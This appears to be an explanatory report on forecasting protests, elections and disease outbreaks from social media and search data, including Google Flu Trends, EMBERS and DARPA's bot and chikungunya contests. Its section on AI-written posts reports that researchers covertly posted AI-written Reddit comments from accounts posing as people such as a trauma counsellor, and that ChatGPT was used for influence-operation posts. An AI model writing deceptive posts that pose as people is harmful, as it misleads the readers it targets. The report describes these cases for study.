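Suppose under-30s are 20 per cent of a city's adults but 50 per cent of its adult Twitter users, and that 60 per cent of the younger users and 20 per cent of the older ones support a strike. Support among all the users is then 40 per cent. Reweighting to match the city's adult population gives each younger user a weight of 0.4 and each older user a weight of 1.6, which lowers the estimate to 28 per cent. This estimate is right only if older Twitter users hold the same views on the strike as older people who don't use Twitter.

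Twitter doesn't publish its users' ages or incomes, so researchers have to estimate them. In *Correcting Sociodemographic Selection Biases for Population Prediction from Social Media*, Giorgi, Lynn and colleagues (2019) estimated the age, gender, income and education of 6 million users from the language of their tweets. They then used the tweets to predict four measures of health and wellbeing in US counties, including deaths from heart disease. Standard reweighting did not improve the predictions and often made them worse.

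One reason was that the estimates clustered too close to the average, and another was that some groups had very few users. If a fifth of a county's adults are over 65 but only one of the 100 users in its sample is, that user gets a weight of 20, and their holiday tweets can distort the county's figures. Merging small groups and correcting the clustered estimates raised accuracy by an average of 17.8 per cent compared with no reweighting.

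Reweighting users by estimated income can increase bias if the estimates are wrong. The typical user in the sample had an estimated income of about $36,000, below the census figure of $48,000, but national surveys suggested that Twitter users were richer than average. If the surveys were right, reweighting by these estimates would give even more weight to well-off users, who were already overrepresented.

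Guessing users' age and gender is harder still across many languages. Wang, Hale and colleagues (2019), in *Demographic Inference and Representative Population Estimates from Multilingual Social Media Data*, built a program that did this from names, short biographies and profile pictures, and worked in 32 languages. Its F1 score was 0.915 for gender but only 0.425 for four broad age groups. The age score ranged from 0.28 in Bosnian to 0.73 in Slovenian and Welsh. Even so, reweighting by these guesses gave better estimates of how many people lived in each European region, though this doesn't show that it would improve estimates of their opinions.

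A representative sample matters much less for a system that looks for announcements than for one that measures the public mood. A single tweet from a union can reveal the date of a march, even if the union's members are unlike the wider public. But the system will miss marches whose organisers use other platforms or none.

### What the platform supplies

Most researchers did not have access to every tweet. The full stream, called the Firehose, was very expensive, so many used the free Streaming API, which returned tweets matching keywords, places or users that the researcher specified. Twitter said the API would supply up to 1 per cent of all tweets, but did not explain how it chose them.

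For *Is the Sample Good Enough?* (2013), Morstatter, Pfeffer and colleagues collected tweets about Syria from Twitter's full Firehose and its free stream for 28 days, starting in December 2011. The Firehose supplied 1,280,344 tweets and the free stream 528,592. On an average day the free stream included 43.5 per cent of the Firehose's tweets, but the share varied widely and fell when traffic rose.

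Changes in the share of tweets that a stream supplies can hide a surge in activity. If the stream supplies 60 per cent of 10,000 tweets on Monday and 25 per cent of 30,000 on Tuesday, a researcher sees a rise of a quarter, from 6,000 to 7,500, although the number of tweets has tripled.

The free stream was also unreliable for identifying the most popular hashtags and users. On some days its ranking of the top hashtags was negatively correlated with the true ranking, while random samples of the same size ranked them well. On average, it identified only about four of the ten users retweeted by the most people each day. Combining several days of data made it better at identifying the top 100 users, but a forecaster may not be able to wait that long.

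The stream did better with tweets that carried coordinates. It returned about 90 per cent of them, probably because the researchers had asked for everything sent from the area around Syria. Tweets with coordinates made up only about 1 per cent of all the tweets they wanted.

*When is it Biased?* (2014) proposes checking the free stream against a random 1 per cent sample of all tweets, which Twitter also offered. If a topic makes up 10 per cent of Twitter, the random sample contains only a tenth as many tweets about it as the free stream can supply, but in the right proportions. Researchers can therefore work with the free stream and use the random sample to find periods when the stream is misleading.

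Even a perfectly random sample of tweets can miss small events. EMBERS's researchers used a 10 per cent sample for some of their work. If only three tweets mention a village protest, a random sample of that size has a 73 per cent chance (0.9³) of containing none of them.

### What the words mean

Words like "march", "fight" and "strike" are as common in sport as in politics. Requiring a date and place removes most of the confusion, as it did in HRL's system, but models that count words don't have this filter.

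Irony and jokes are harder for a program to recognise. Phillips and colleagues describe a classifier that sorted tweets mentioning suicide into seven groups, including real intent, news reports, condolences and flippant remarks, with an F1 score of 0.69. Protest forecasting involves a similar problem, because a tweet such as "I'm going to riot if they cancel this show" can be mistaken for a real threat.

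Most programs that score tweets as positive or negative have been only slightly better than guessing on politics, according to Gayo-Avello's survey *I Wanted to Predict Elections with Twitter* (2012). Their results can also be unstable. One team found a correlation of 0.73 between the mood of tweets about President Barack Obama and his approval ratings. A second team using the same method on slightly different dates got 0.22.

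A repost has a new date even if its content is years old, so a video of a past riot can look like evidence of a new one. Comparing posts with an archive catches exact copies but may miss a video that someone has filmed from a screen or posted with a new caption.

Vocabulary changes too, which is why EMBERS learned new words from each day's tweets, at the risk of picking up irrelevant ones.

Repetition makes all of these errors worse. Phillips and colleagues compare social media users to sensors that influence one another. If one of 100 thermometers is faulty, its readings will differ from those of the other 99. But after the 2013 Boston Marathon bombing, users of Reddit and other sites passed on one another's suspicions until many had settled on Sunil Tripathi as a suspect, a missing student who had nothing to do with the attack. A thousand posts repeating a rumour are closer to one piece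 of evidence than to a thousand. Grouping near-identical posts helps, but it misses posts in which people put the rumour in their own words.

### Posts that are missing

Researchers who collect posts after an event miss those that users or the platform have since deleted. When Wang, Hale and colleagues went back to 20,273 Twitter accounts that an earlier team had classified, about 8 per cent were no longer available. This loss did little harm because the share of accounts belonging to organisations was unchanged. After a crackdown, deletions could do much more harm, since the people who called for the protest have the most reason to delete their posts.

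A live system avoids this by saving posts as they arrive, as EMBERS did. But such a system also saves spam that the platform later removes, so a model trained on cleaned-up data may do worse in live use.

Censorship removes some of the posts most useful for forecasting protests. In a 2013 study of Chinese social media, Gary King, Jennifer Pan and Margaret Roberts found that censors often left criticism of the government alone but deleted posts that might lead to street protests. A forecaster could therefore see many angry posts but none about planned protests. One partial remedy is to check posts repeatedly and treat a burst of deletions as a warning sign.

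An internet shutdown can make unrest look like calm in social media data. Egypt's government cut off almost all internet access on 28 January 2011, at the height of the uprising, and restored it about five days later. A model that counted the missing posts as a lack of protest talk would have wrongly forecast calm. Forecasters can avoid this mistake by recording the missing days as unknown and monitoring internet traffic separately, but they still lose the posts that would have shown where people planned to gather.

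### DARPA's contest to find bots

Some of the noise is deliberate. Before a 2010 US Senate election in Massachusetts, a Republican group used fake Twitter accounts to send a smear about the Democratic candidate to selected users. Some of them passed it on, so the rumour could keep spreading without the fake accounts.

DARPA studied this kind of manipulation in its Social Media in Strategic Communication (SMISC) programme, which began in 2011. In early 2015 it held a four-week contest to find "influence bots", automated accounts that pose as people to sway opinion. *The DARPA Twitter Bot Challenge* (Subrahmanian, Azaria and colleagues, 2016) describes the contest's design and results.

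The data came from late 2014, when several groups ran bots to argue against anti-vaccine activists on Twitter. The company Pacific Social had recorded which accounts were bots, so the organisers knew the right answers. They replayed the tweets on an imitation of Twitter with 7,038 accounts and about 4.1 million tweets. Six teams looked for the 39 bots without knowing how many there were.

Teams earned one point for each correct guess and lost a quarter of a point for each wrong one. A team that found every bot also earned a point for each day left in the contest.

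| Team | Bots found | Wrong guesses | Days left | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentimetrix | 39 | 1 | 12 | 50.75 |
| University of Southern California | 39 | 0 | 6 | 45 |
| Indiana and Michigan universities | 39 | 7 | 6 | 43.25 |
| IBM | 39 | 4 | 5 | 43 |
| Boston Fusion | 39 | 9 | 5 | 41.75 |
| Georgia Tech | 38 | 56 | 0 | 24 |

These results are impressive because only one account in 180 was a bot. A filter that caught 90 per cent of the bots but wrongly flagged 1 per cent of the other accounts would have flagged 35 bots and 70 real users.

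Sentimetrix, the winner, started by finding four bots by hand. The teams looked for stock photos, odd grammar, and inconsistent profiles, such as a picture of an older bearded man with the username MaryJones17. Bots often follow one another to look popular, and those from the same program behave alike, so Sentimetrix could use the first four to find 25 more. It then trained a classifier on the accounts it had identified and used it to find the last ten.

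Some of the bots first posted against vaccination to win over activists who opposed it, and later posted in favour of it. Sentimetrix detected these bots by tracking how the opinions each account posted changed over time.

The contest was easier than real detection because the teams learned immediately from a server whether each guess was right, whereas someone hunting bots on a live platform may never find out. The teams also knew the topic and which side the bots were on. The top three teams all concluded that machine learning was not enough and that people had to take part. OSI's rules, by contrast, did not let anyone remove suspicious alerts by hand.

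### Posts written by AI

Several of the 2015 clues are much less useful now that language models can write fluent sentences and image generators can supply a new face for every account.

In April 2025 the moderators of r/changemyview, a debating forum on Reddit, revealed that researchers from the University of Zurich had secretly posted more than 1,000 AI-written comments there over several months. Some accounts posed as people with relevant personal experience, such as a trauma counsellor. According to the researchers, nobody on the forum had said they suspected the comments were AI-written.

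Governments and political groups can do the same on a larger scale. OpenAI reported in June 2025 that it had banned accounts, probably in China, that used ChatGPT to write posts for TikTok, X, Reddit and Facebook, along with replies that made some of the posts look popular. OpenAI said using AI had not generally brought such operations a bigger audience.

Fake accounts with a small audience are less worrying for voters than for forecasters. Twenty of them can supply the retweets that EMBERS's planned protest model required, even if no real person reads the posts. Someone could invent a march to trigger an alert, or flood a real hashtag with nonsense so that nobody can find the meeting place.

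Detectors can still look for coordination, since accounts under one operator may post at the same times, share the same links or follow one another, even if their language seems natural. These signs are ambiguous for protests because real activists also agree on a hashtag and post together at a set hour. A strict detector could therefore remove posts that a forecaster needs.

### Simulating how information spreads

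DARPA next tried to simulate whole platforms in a programme known as SocialSim. It did so because the US government relied on small teams of experts to speculate about how information might spread online, and nobody knew how accurate they were, according to DARPA's *Computational Simulation of Online Social Behavior*. The programme aimed to help analyse disinformation campaigns and get information to people after disasters. The University of Central Florida's *DARPA SocialSim* gives the university's share as $6.2 million, for work from October 2017 to December 2021.

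One of its contests used GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. Teams received records of past activity and had to simulate the site's activity in February 2018, including which user would do what to which project and when. *Massive Multi-Agent Data-Driven Simulations of the GitHub Ecosystem* (Blythe, Bollenbacher and colleagues, 2019) describes one of the winning entries, which simulated about 3 million users taking 30 million actions.

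The team tested six models. The most successful overall was also one of the simplest, and simulated users repeating their past behaviour. If a user had taken 20 actions a month, 15 on one project and 5 on another, the simulated user acted at the same rate and chose the first project 75 per cent of the time.

More elaborate models, which predicted new links between users and projects or copied general patterns of behaviour, did better on some measures but not overall. The researchers attribute this to GitHub users changing their habits slowly and to the simple model keeping a separate record for each user. But a simulated user in the simple model never interacts with a new project unless the modeller adds a rule for it. This is a weakness for forecasting protests, which often involve people doing something they have not done before.

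Later SocialSim tests dealt with politics, including the Venezuelan crisis of early 2019, when Juan Guaidó and Nicolás Maduro both claimed to be president. *Social-Media Activity Forecasting with Exogenous Information Signals* (2021) compared forecasts from past online activity alone with forecasts that also used outside sources such as news. The outside sources generally improved the forecasts, probably because past activity alone gives little warning of a peak in posting caused by offline events.

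Events in Venezuela helped to predict what people would post, whereas protest forecasting uses posts to predict events. SocialSim's models forecast online activity, so even a perfectly accurate one would not have predicted whether people would protest.

Newer simulators use language models to play the users, and testing them fairly is difficult. *Rethinking Social Simulation in Open-Population Systems* (2026) compared a new system with three older methods that were told who would really post next, which no forecaster can know. The new system outperformed them without that information. *Bias Cascade* (2026) points out that most tests check whether simulated posts resemble real ones, while few check whether a change, such as a government's denial of a rumour, has the same effect in the simulation as in reality.

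### Election forecasts from tweets

Elections are a good test of social media forecasts because their dates are fixed and their results are recorded. However, it is easy to "predict" a result that is already known, and Gayo-Avello (2012), in *A meta-analysis of state-of-the-art electoral prediction from Twitter data*, found that every study he reviewed had been written after the vote.

The most famous study comparing tweets with election results, on Germany's 2009 federal election, reported that each party's share of tweets was close to its share of votes. The average error was 1.65 percentage points, nearly as good as the polls. But the study counted only the parties already in parliament. When critics repeated the work with all the parties, the Pirate Party, a new party popular online, came first with 34.8 per cent of the mentions, though it got 2.1 per cent of the vote. Changing the collection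 dates also changed the error a great deal.

This can happen without cheating. A researcher who can choose among five collection periods, two ways of counting tweets and two lists of parties has 20 possible versions of the forecast. If each has a 10 per cent chance of matching the result by luck, and the versions are independent, there is an 88 per cent chance that at least one will match. Real versions overlap, so the chance is lower, but a researcher who already knows the result can easily find good reasons for preferring the version that worked. Journals are also less likely to publish failed forecasts.

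A better test is to apply the same methods to several elections. Gayo-Avello and two colleagues did this for six US Senate races in 2010, using the number of tweets about each candidate and then a measure of how positive the tweets were:

| State | Counting tweets | Error (points) | Measuring sentiment | Error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Massachusetts | Wrong | 6.3 | Right | 1.2 |
| Colorado | Wrong | 24.6 | Right | 12.4 |
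| Nevada | Right | 2.1 | Wrong | 4.7 |
| California | Right | 3.8 | Wrong | 6.3 |
| Kentucky | Right | 39.6 | Right | 1.2 |
| Delaware | Wrong | 26.5 | Wrong | 19.8 |

Each method picked three of the six winners, which is no better than chance. Tweet counts could have looked promising in a study of Nevada alone, as could sentiment analysis in a study of Massachusetts alone. Picking the winner is also a weak test of accuracy, since tweet counts predicted the right winner in Kentucky with an error of nearly 40 points.

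Gayo-Avello adds that a coin toss is too weak a baseline because incumbents usually win. Phillips and colleagues give the example of New Zealand's 2011 election, where counting candidates' Facebook friends picked only 16.7 per cent of the winners. A model using facts such as who held the seat picked 88.1 per cent. Adding Facebook data raised that to 90.5 per cent, so the last figure alone would greatly overstate Facebook's contribution.

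His main advice to researchers was to predict an election before it happens. Roberto Cerina did so in 2024 with a system that used a language model to "poll" users of X, described in *PoSSUM* (Cerina, 2025). To avoid sampling only political enthusiasts, the system looked for people who had recently posted about politics or other popular topics. OpenAI's GPT-4o read each person's profile and posts and guessed their age, sex, past vote and current choice. Cerina then reweighted the answers to match the population.

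He published five of these polls during the campaign. The last, based on 1,054 users in late October, gave Donald Trump a 65 per cent chance of winning and correctly predicted the winner in 50 of 51 contests (the states and Washington, DC).

This is much better evidence than a retrospective study, but 50 out of 51 is less impressive than it sounds. Forecasting that every state would vote as it had in 2020 would have been right in 45, and the instructions to GPT-4o included the 2020 results. The system's advantage was five states, all closely fought. Such states tend to swing together, so the advantage counts as roughly one good forecast of the national mood, and one election is too few to tell how often the method would repeat it.

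### Losing access to the data

Much of the research on Twitter depended on data that is no longer free. In February 2023, a few months after Elon Musk bought the company, Twitter announced that it would end free access, and it closed its programme for academic researchers the same year. Cerina paid $100 for every 10,000 posts in 2024. At that price, other projects would have cost:

| Data | Posts | Cost at Cerina's price |
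|---|---|---|
| Full set of tweets on Syria, 2011–12 | 1.3 million | $12,800 |
| DARPA's bot contest | 4.1 million | $41,000 |
| EMBERS's sample from Latin America, 2012–14 | 500 million | $5 million |

Larger plans may cost less per post, but Cerina considered them too expensive for most users of his method. An intelligence agency could still afford them, so outside researchers probably lose more. They can no longer cheaply repeat a test like the one that exposed the problem with the German election forecast.

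Many young people have also moved elsewhere. In Pew's 2026 survey, 65 per cent of Americans aged 18 to 29 used TikTok, about twice the share who used X. On TikTok, a call to protest may be spoken in a video or appear as text on the screen, so a system has to transcribe the speech or read the text before it can look for a date. Telegram has private groups as well as public channels that anyone can follow. Discord divides its users among separate chat rooms called servers, and a forecaster has to know that a server exists before joining it. None of these platforms offers a single searchable stream like the one EMBERS relied on.

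Before Nepal's uprising of September 2025, young Nepalis had been sharing TikTok videos that contrasted the luxurious lives of politicians' children with ordinary people's poverty. On 4 September the government ordered internet providers to block 26 platforms that had not registered with it, including Facebook, YouTube, X and Discord. TikTok had registered and stayed online, and many people used VPNs, which disguise a user's location, to reach the blocked platforms.

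On 8 September large crowds marched in Kathmandu, and police killed at least 19 people around the country. The prime minister, K. P. Sharma Oli, resigned the next day. Users of a Discord server with more than 100,000 members then debated who should lead an interim government and voted for Sushila Karki, a former chief justice, who took office on 12 September.

The block would have disrupted a model that counted posts on X. The TikTok videos were public but hard for a text-based system to read, and forecasters would have had to find the Discord server before they could use it. But the organisers had announced the Kathmandu rally in advance, and newspapers had widely reported the block. An EMBERS-style system could have forecast a protest with the correct city and date without indicating that the government would fall a day later.

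## Forecasting disease outbreaks from open sources

Diseases are easier to forecast than protests in two ways. Official case counts arrive late, so even an estimate of how many people are ill today is useful. Infections also spread from person to person in fairly regular ways, which epidemiologists have modelled for about a century.

In the United States, nearly 3,000 clinics and other providers report to the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) each week what share of visits were for influenza-like illness, meaning a fever with a cough or sore throat. The CDC publishes its first figure six days after the week ends and revises it as late reports come in (Kandula and Shaman, 2019, *Reappraising the utility of Google Flu Trends*). In Latin America the delay is usually at least a week, according to *Improved Real-Time Influenza Surveillance*.

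Suppose a week ends on Saturday 10 January, and the first official flu figure for that week is due on Friday 16 January. An estimate made on 11 January of how much flu there was that week is a nowcast, and a prediction made the same day for the week ending 31 January is a forecast. Nowcasting a protest is much less useful, because newspapers will probably report it the next day.

Disease forecasts can also use the way infections multiply. If each person with flu infects 1.5 others, 100 cases lead to 150 new ones, then 225, then about 338. Growth slows as people recover and become immune, so new cases tend to rise and fall in a curve that a model can fit. The forecast depends on how many people are infected now, so a better nowcast also improves the forecast.

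### How Google chose its search terms

Google Flu Trends, which ran from 2008 to 2015, estimated flu activity from what people typed into Google's search engine. Ginsberg, Mohebbi and colleagues (2009), in *Detecting influenza epidemics using search engine query data*, describe the first version, which used this formula:

logit(P) = β₀ + β₁ × logit(Q)

P is the share of doctor's visits for flu-like illness, and Q is the share of searches related to flu. The logit of a share x is the natural logarithm of its odds, x / (1 − x). If β₁ were 1, the odds that a visit was for flu-like illness would double whenever the odds that a search was related to flu doubled.

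To decide which searches were about flu, Google's researchers took the 50 million most common US searches and tested how well each one alone matched the CDC's figures in nine regions. They fitted the formula to three-quarters of the weeks, tested it on the rest, and repeated this until every week had been in a test. Then they ranked the searches by their average correlation with the official figures, added them to the model one at a time, and found that it did best with the top 45.

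The program had no information about which searches related to flu, but all 45 did. Of the next 55 on the list, 19 were unrelated to flu, including some about high school basketball, which is played in winter. The 81st was "oscar nominations", and adding it made the model much worse.

Ginsberg and colleagues then tested the model on 42 weeks from 2007 and 2008 that they had not used to build it. Its estimates had an average correlation of 0.97 with the CDC's figures and were available one to two weeks earlier. The researchers warned that a panic, or the recall of a popular cold remedy, might lead healthy people to search for flu and make the estimates too high.

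### Too low in 2009, too high in 2013

In spring 2009 a new flu virus, H1N1, reached the United States, and Google Flu Trends almost completely missed the first wave. In late 2012 it made the opposite mistake. Olson, Konty and colleagues (2013), in *Reassessing Google Flu Trends Data for Detection of Seasonal and Pandemic Influenza*, give these figures for the share of visits due to flu-like illness in the worst week:

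| Outbreak and place | Official figure | Google's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Spring 2009, United States | 2.7% | 1.5% |
| Spring 2009, New York City | 14.3% | 1.4% |
| 2012–13, United States | 6.1% | 10.6% |
| 2012–13, Mid-Atlantic states | 5.7% | 13.0% |
| 2012–13, New York City | 5.9% | 12.7% |

Google's model failed in 2009 because people searched less than expected for complications of flu such as bronchitis and pneumonia, not because of the panic that Google's researchers had feared. Searches for complications made up about 48 per cent of the search volume in the original model. People may also use different words when they fall ill in summer. Cook, Conrad and colleagues (2011) found in *Assessing Google Flu Trends Performance in the United States* that the model's correlation with the official figures was only 0.29 in the first wave.

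Google launched a new version that September with about 160 search terms, most of them directly about flu and its symptoms. Its correlation for the first wave was 0.95, but Google had used data from that wave to build the model, so this did not test it. The correlation of 0.985 for the second wave is better evidence, since most of that wave came after the data used to build the model. This was the version that overestimated flu in 2012–13.

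### What had gone wrong

The best-known explanation of the model's errors came in 2014 from the political scientist David Lazer and three colleagues. Google had compared 50 million searches with only 1,152 data points (128 weeks in nine regions), so unrelated searches could match the flu data by chance. If one in a million did, there would be 50 of them, more than the number of terms in the model. Other searches followed the winter rather than the disease, which may help to explain why the model missed an outbreak in spring.

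Google had also changed its search engine. It reported in 2011 that it had begun to suggest related searches, and in early 2012 that it was showing possible diagnoses to people who searched for symptoms such as a fever. Someone who typed "cough" might then look up flu treatments without having flu, and the model would count this as a sign of illness. Searches for flu treatments, and for how to tell flu from a cold, closely followed the model's errors. Alarming press coverage may have increased the errors in 2012–13, but it can't explain why the estimates were too high in 100 of the 108 weeks from August 2011.

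The most damaging finding was that a forecaster could have done better without search data. A simple projection from the CDC's earlier figures had an average error of 0.311 percentage points, against 0.486 for Google Flu Trends. Even projections from three-week-old CDC data were more accurate than Google Flu Trends. The 0.97 correlation in the original test had looked impressive partly because nobody had compared it with this baseline.

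Outsiders could do little to check or repair the model, because Google never published its list of 45 searches.

### Combining searches with official data

Lazer's group also found that the searches were still useful when combined with official data. Google's errors followed a pattern, with one week's overestimate usually following another. A model that used the CDC's earlier figures, Google's estimates and Google's recent errors had an average error of 0.232 points, about half Google's own error and a quarter less than the error from official data alone. Lazer, Kennedy and colleagues agreed in *Twitter* (2014), a reply to researchers who tracked flu on Twitter, that Google's problems were not inherent in the field.

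*Accurate estimation of influenza epidemics using Google search data via ARGO* (2015) describes a more complete fix for Google's method. ARGO combines past flu figures with search data and recalculates the weight of each search term every week, so it can adapt when people's habits or the search engine change. Most search terms added nothing once the model included recent flu levels, so ARGO kept an average of 14 of the 100 candidates each week, whereas Google's method used 45 terms.

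Kandula and Shaman think critics were too hard on Google Flu Trends. They point out that most studies compared its estimates with the CDC's final figures, which nobody had at the time, and ignored the errors in the first figures that officials had to rely on. But even leaving out the 2012–13 season, when Google's estimates were badly wrong, their average squared error was about 2.5 times that of the CDC's first figures.

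Kandula and Shaman's own correction used the latest three weeks of data from both sources. It cut the squared error of Google's estimates by 44 per cent in the other seasons and, according to their results table, by 89 per cent in 2012–13. They conclude that the corrected estimates were more accurate than the CDC's first figures, but their tables don't clearly support this. The tables give an error of 0.215 for the corrected estimates and, over a slightly different period, 0.143 for the first figures.

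The corrected estimates arrived about a week earlier. Adding them to a standard statistical model reduced its squared error by 10 per cent for forecasts one week ahead and by 19 to 25 per cent for forecasts two to four weeks ahead. Most of the gain probably came from having one more week of data.

### Flu in Latin America

The EMBERS team combined sources from the start in its flu forecasts for OSI. *Forecasting a Moving Target* (Chakraborty, Khadivi and colleagues, 2014) describes weekly forecasts for 15 countries from January to August 2013. The team predicted the number of flu-like cases each country reported to the Pan American Health Organization (PAHO), two weeks beyond the latest available count.

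The system made a separate forecast from each source by finding past weeks when both the source's data and the case counts resembled the current ones. It then combined the forecasts, weighting each source by its past performance. This worked slightly better than putting all the data into one model.

The researchers scored forecasts from 0 to 4. The formula printed in their paper measures error, but their tables treat 4 as perfect, so the score appears to be:

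score = 4 × (1 − |actual − forecast| / the largest of actual, forecast and 10)

If the forecast is 75 cases and the actual count is 100, the score is 3. The 10 keeps small errors, such as forecasting one case when there were none, from lowering the score much.

The full system had an average score of 3.00. The team also tested each source alone and removed one source at a time:

| Source | Score using this source | Score of the full system without it |
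|---|---|---|
| Weather | 2.75 | 2.69 |
| HealthMap, which collects news of outbreaks | 2.68 | 2.75 |
| Twitter | 2.57 | 2.80 |
| Google searches for 114 flu-related words | 2.46 | 2.86 |
| Google Flu Trends (six countries only) | 2.46 | 2.96 |

Weather was the most useful source, which makes sense because humidity affects how flu spreads. Twitter also helped, although the program had to distinguish the Spanish word "gripe" (flu) from the English word for a complaint. The table doesn't show how much any of these sources added to the official counts, because every model also used past counts and the paper gives no score for a forecast from those counts alone, the baseline that Google Flu Trends failed to beat.

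The counts were themselves unreliable, because countries kept revising them. If a country first reports 200 cases for a week and later raises the figure to 300, a model that uses the first number may conclude that an epidemic is fading. The team therefore estimated the final count from the early one:

final count = a₀ + a₁ × weeks of updates + a₂ × current count + a₃ × size of the sample behind it

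It fitted these coefficients separately for each country and for the high, middle and low parts of the flu season. The correction raised the average score by only 0.05, but Mexico's rose from 3.00 to 3.13 and Paraguay's from 2.81 to 3.08.

Members of the team later wrote in *What to know before forecasting the flu* (Chakraborty, Lewis and colleagues, 2018) that they had won OSI's disease contest. They also acknowledged that a "forecast" of one or two weeks is really a nowcast, because the official data are already that late. Counts for Argentina, Colombia and Mexico could take more than ten weeks to settle. Predicting the peak of a flu season seven weeks ahead is much harder, because the tweets and searches from those weeks don't exist yet.

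### Restaurant tables and hospital car parks

OSI's researchers also looked for signs of illness in sources with no obvious connection to health. People with flu stay at home, so restaurants should have more free tables during an epidemic. For *Guess Who's Not Coming to Dinner?*, Nsoesie, Buckeridge and Brownstein (2014) searched the booking site OpenTable every day from September 2012 to April 2013 and recorded what share of restaurants had a table for two. They could not get data on cancelled bookings, though people often describe the source that way.

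They compared the results with flu data for four US cities, five Mexican cities and Mexico as a whole. Some correlations were above 0.7, including those for Atlanta at lunchtime and Baltimore at 7 p.m. There was no significant correlation in Boston, Cancun, Guadalajara or Puebla.

This is weak evidence. The researchers calculated 300 correlations, so about 15 would have passed the usual 5 per cent test by chance. About 30 did, many of them for neighbouring times of day in Atlanta. Most of those 30 were also correlations with Google Flu Trends, in the season when its estimates were least accurate.

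When Chakraborty and colleagues added restaurant data to their flu forecasts for Mexico, the score fell by 0.01. Restaurants may also empty for reasons other than flu, such as street protests, so the data need a lot of filtering before they can be used to track flu.

Another project counted cars outside hospitals. *Monitoring Disease Trends using Hospital Traffic Data from High Resolution Satellite Imagery* used 2,890 images of 54 hospitals in Mexico, Argentina and Chile, taken between January 2010 and May 2013. In Chile, the car parks were fullest one to three months before the peak of flu. In Mexico, they were sometimes fullest before the peak and sometimes after it, so they gave little warning. Flu forecasts are also usually weekly, and the project had little more than one image per hospital per month.

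### Rare diseases

Methods that work for flu don't transfer easily to a disease with only a handful of cases, because there is no regular curve to fit. For such diseases, OSI's researchers built SourceSeer, which searched news, blogs and tweets for unusual reports. Rekatsinas, Ghosh and colleagues explain in *SourceSeer* that it used a topic model to work out which places each source covers. A topic model is a program that finds groups of words that tend to occur together. SourceSeer then looked for sudden changes in what each source published.

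The same number of articles can mean different things in different outlets. If a local paper in southern Chile rarely mentions hantavirus, a dangerous infection that people catch from rodents, three articles in a week may indicate an outbreak, while the same number on a national health site may be routine.

SourceSeer combined the sources with a method called multiplicative weights. In a simple version, every source starts with a weight of 1, and the program halves that weight each time the source is wrong. After three mistakes, a source has a weight of 0.125, so it takes nine such sources to outweigh one that has made none.

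*Forecasting rare disease outbreaks from open source indicators* (Rekatsinas, Ghosh and colleagues, 2017) tested SourceSeer on 15 months of hantavirus data from several Latin American countries. The paper reports that SourceSeer was more accurate than several baselines and could forecast outbreaks in places that had not reported any before. However, the case data came from HealthMap, which relies heavily on news, so SourceSeer may have been predicting partly where journalists would write about hantavirus. It would also have had no data on outbreaks that nobody reported.

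### DARPA's chikungunya contest

Chikungunya, a virus that causes severe joint pain, reached the Caribbean in December 2013. Hardly anyone in the Americas was immune, and health officials expected it to spread. DARPA used the live epidemic to test forecasting methods. It invited teams to predict the total number of cases in each country and territory, week by week, from September 2014 to February 2015, and 38 teams took part.

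The teams could use any public data, including social media, and any private data they had obtained themselves. They submitted a new forecast every month. These forecasts were worth 70 of the 100 points, a forecast of the peak was worth 10, and the description of methods and data was worth 20. The four-month forecast, due on 1 November, was worth more than any other forecast, at 20 points.

Del Valle, McMahon and colleagues (2018), in *Summary results of the 2014-2015 DARPA Chikungunya challenge*, describe the six leading entries. Joceline Lega and Heidi Brown of the University of Arizona won $150,000 with a model that estimated how fast the outbreak was growing from its size so far. In its simplest form:

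new cases per week = r × N × (1 − N/K)

N is the number of cases so far, K the final number and r the early growth rate. If K is 100,000 and r is 0.2, there are 1,800 new cases a week when the total is 10,000. New cases peak at 5,000 a week when the total reaches 50,000, and fall back to 1,800 a week when it reaches 90,000. The model had no separate inputs for mosquitoes, weather or travel, since their effects already showed in the speed of the outbreak. Lega and Brown adjusted the curve for each country by hand, using sliders on a screen.

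Mark Leany of Utah Valley University came second with a similar S-shaped curve, which he fitted by hand in Excel. It described about half of the countries well and did best where there were many cases. The next two entries also used curves fitted to the reported cases.

Two of the six simulated the causes of the epidemic. One modelled infections between people and mosquitoes and the movement of infected people between countries, then took the median of 2,000 simulations. Its overall totals were fairly accurate, but its five-month forecast underestimated five large outbreaks by more than half. The other combined data on mosquito habitats, climate and airline travel.

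Simpler models seemed to do better, and teams that used more data sources were not more accurate. Del Valle and colleagues call their analysis cursory, and with so few leading teams it can't distinguish the effect of a method from the skill of the team using it. Their abstract links population data to better forecasts, but their results link it to worse ones. Information about dengue, which the same mosquitoes carry, was associated with smaller errors. So were online searches, perhaps because teams used the internet to check and correct the official counts.

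Those counts were poor, and countries reported them late and irregularly. By the end of the contest, countries had reported 1,247,359 cases, of which laboratories had confirmed only 24,982, or 2 per cent. The team that studied mosquito habitats noticed that countries reported intensively at first and less later, which it called "surveillance fatigue". A fall in reported cases could therefore reflect less reporting rather than less illness.

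This may be why simple curves did well. A curve fitted to reported cases also reflects how people report them, while a simulation of mosquitoes and travellers predicts infections that may never be reported. The contest scored forecasts against reported cases, so its results are weaker evidence about which method best predicts the disease itself.

DARPA said in *CHIKV Challenge Announces Winners, Progress toward Forecasting the Spread of Infectious Diseases* (2015) that the top teams had doubled their accuracy every two months. Some of that improvement was inevitable because the teams were forecasting running totals of cases, and by late November about 73 per cent of the final total had already been reported. Each new forecast also covered a shorter period. Forecasting the peak was harder, and only some of the teams got the exact week right, in only a few countries.

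### What the public hubs use now

The CDC began its own flu forecasting contests in the 2013–14 season, when it encouraged teams to use digital data such as tweets and searches. The contests' successor, FluSight, is a public hub where research teams submit weekly forecasts during the flu season, which the CDC combines. Teams now mainly forecast how many people will be admitted to hospital with confirmed flu, up to three weeks ahead. This measure is more specific than flu-like illness, which includes many other infections.

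The main inputs in 2025–26 were official health data, above all recent hospital admissions. The CDC's hubs for COVID-19 and RSV, another respiratory virus, work in much the same way and also forecast emergency department visits. Teams may add other sources, such as weather, wastewater tests or Google searches. The hubs do not supply social media data, and teams seem to make little use of it in their models, although the rules allow it.

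Research on digital signals continues outside the hubs. The CDC helped fund *Combining digital data streams and epidemic networks for real time outbreak detection* (2025), which takes its data from Delphi Epidata, a public collection of health data run by Carnegie Mellon University.

Relying on hospital data is also risky because reporting can stop. The federal requirement for US hospitals to report flu and COVID-19 admissions lapsed in May 2024 and did not return until November. Search and Twitter data can still come in during such a gap, but a model like ARGO also needs recent official figures to correct them.

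## Language models and today's warning systems

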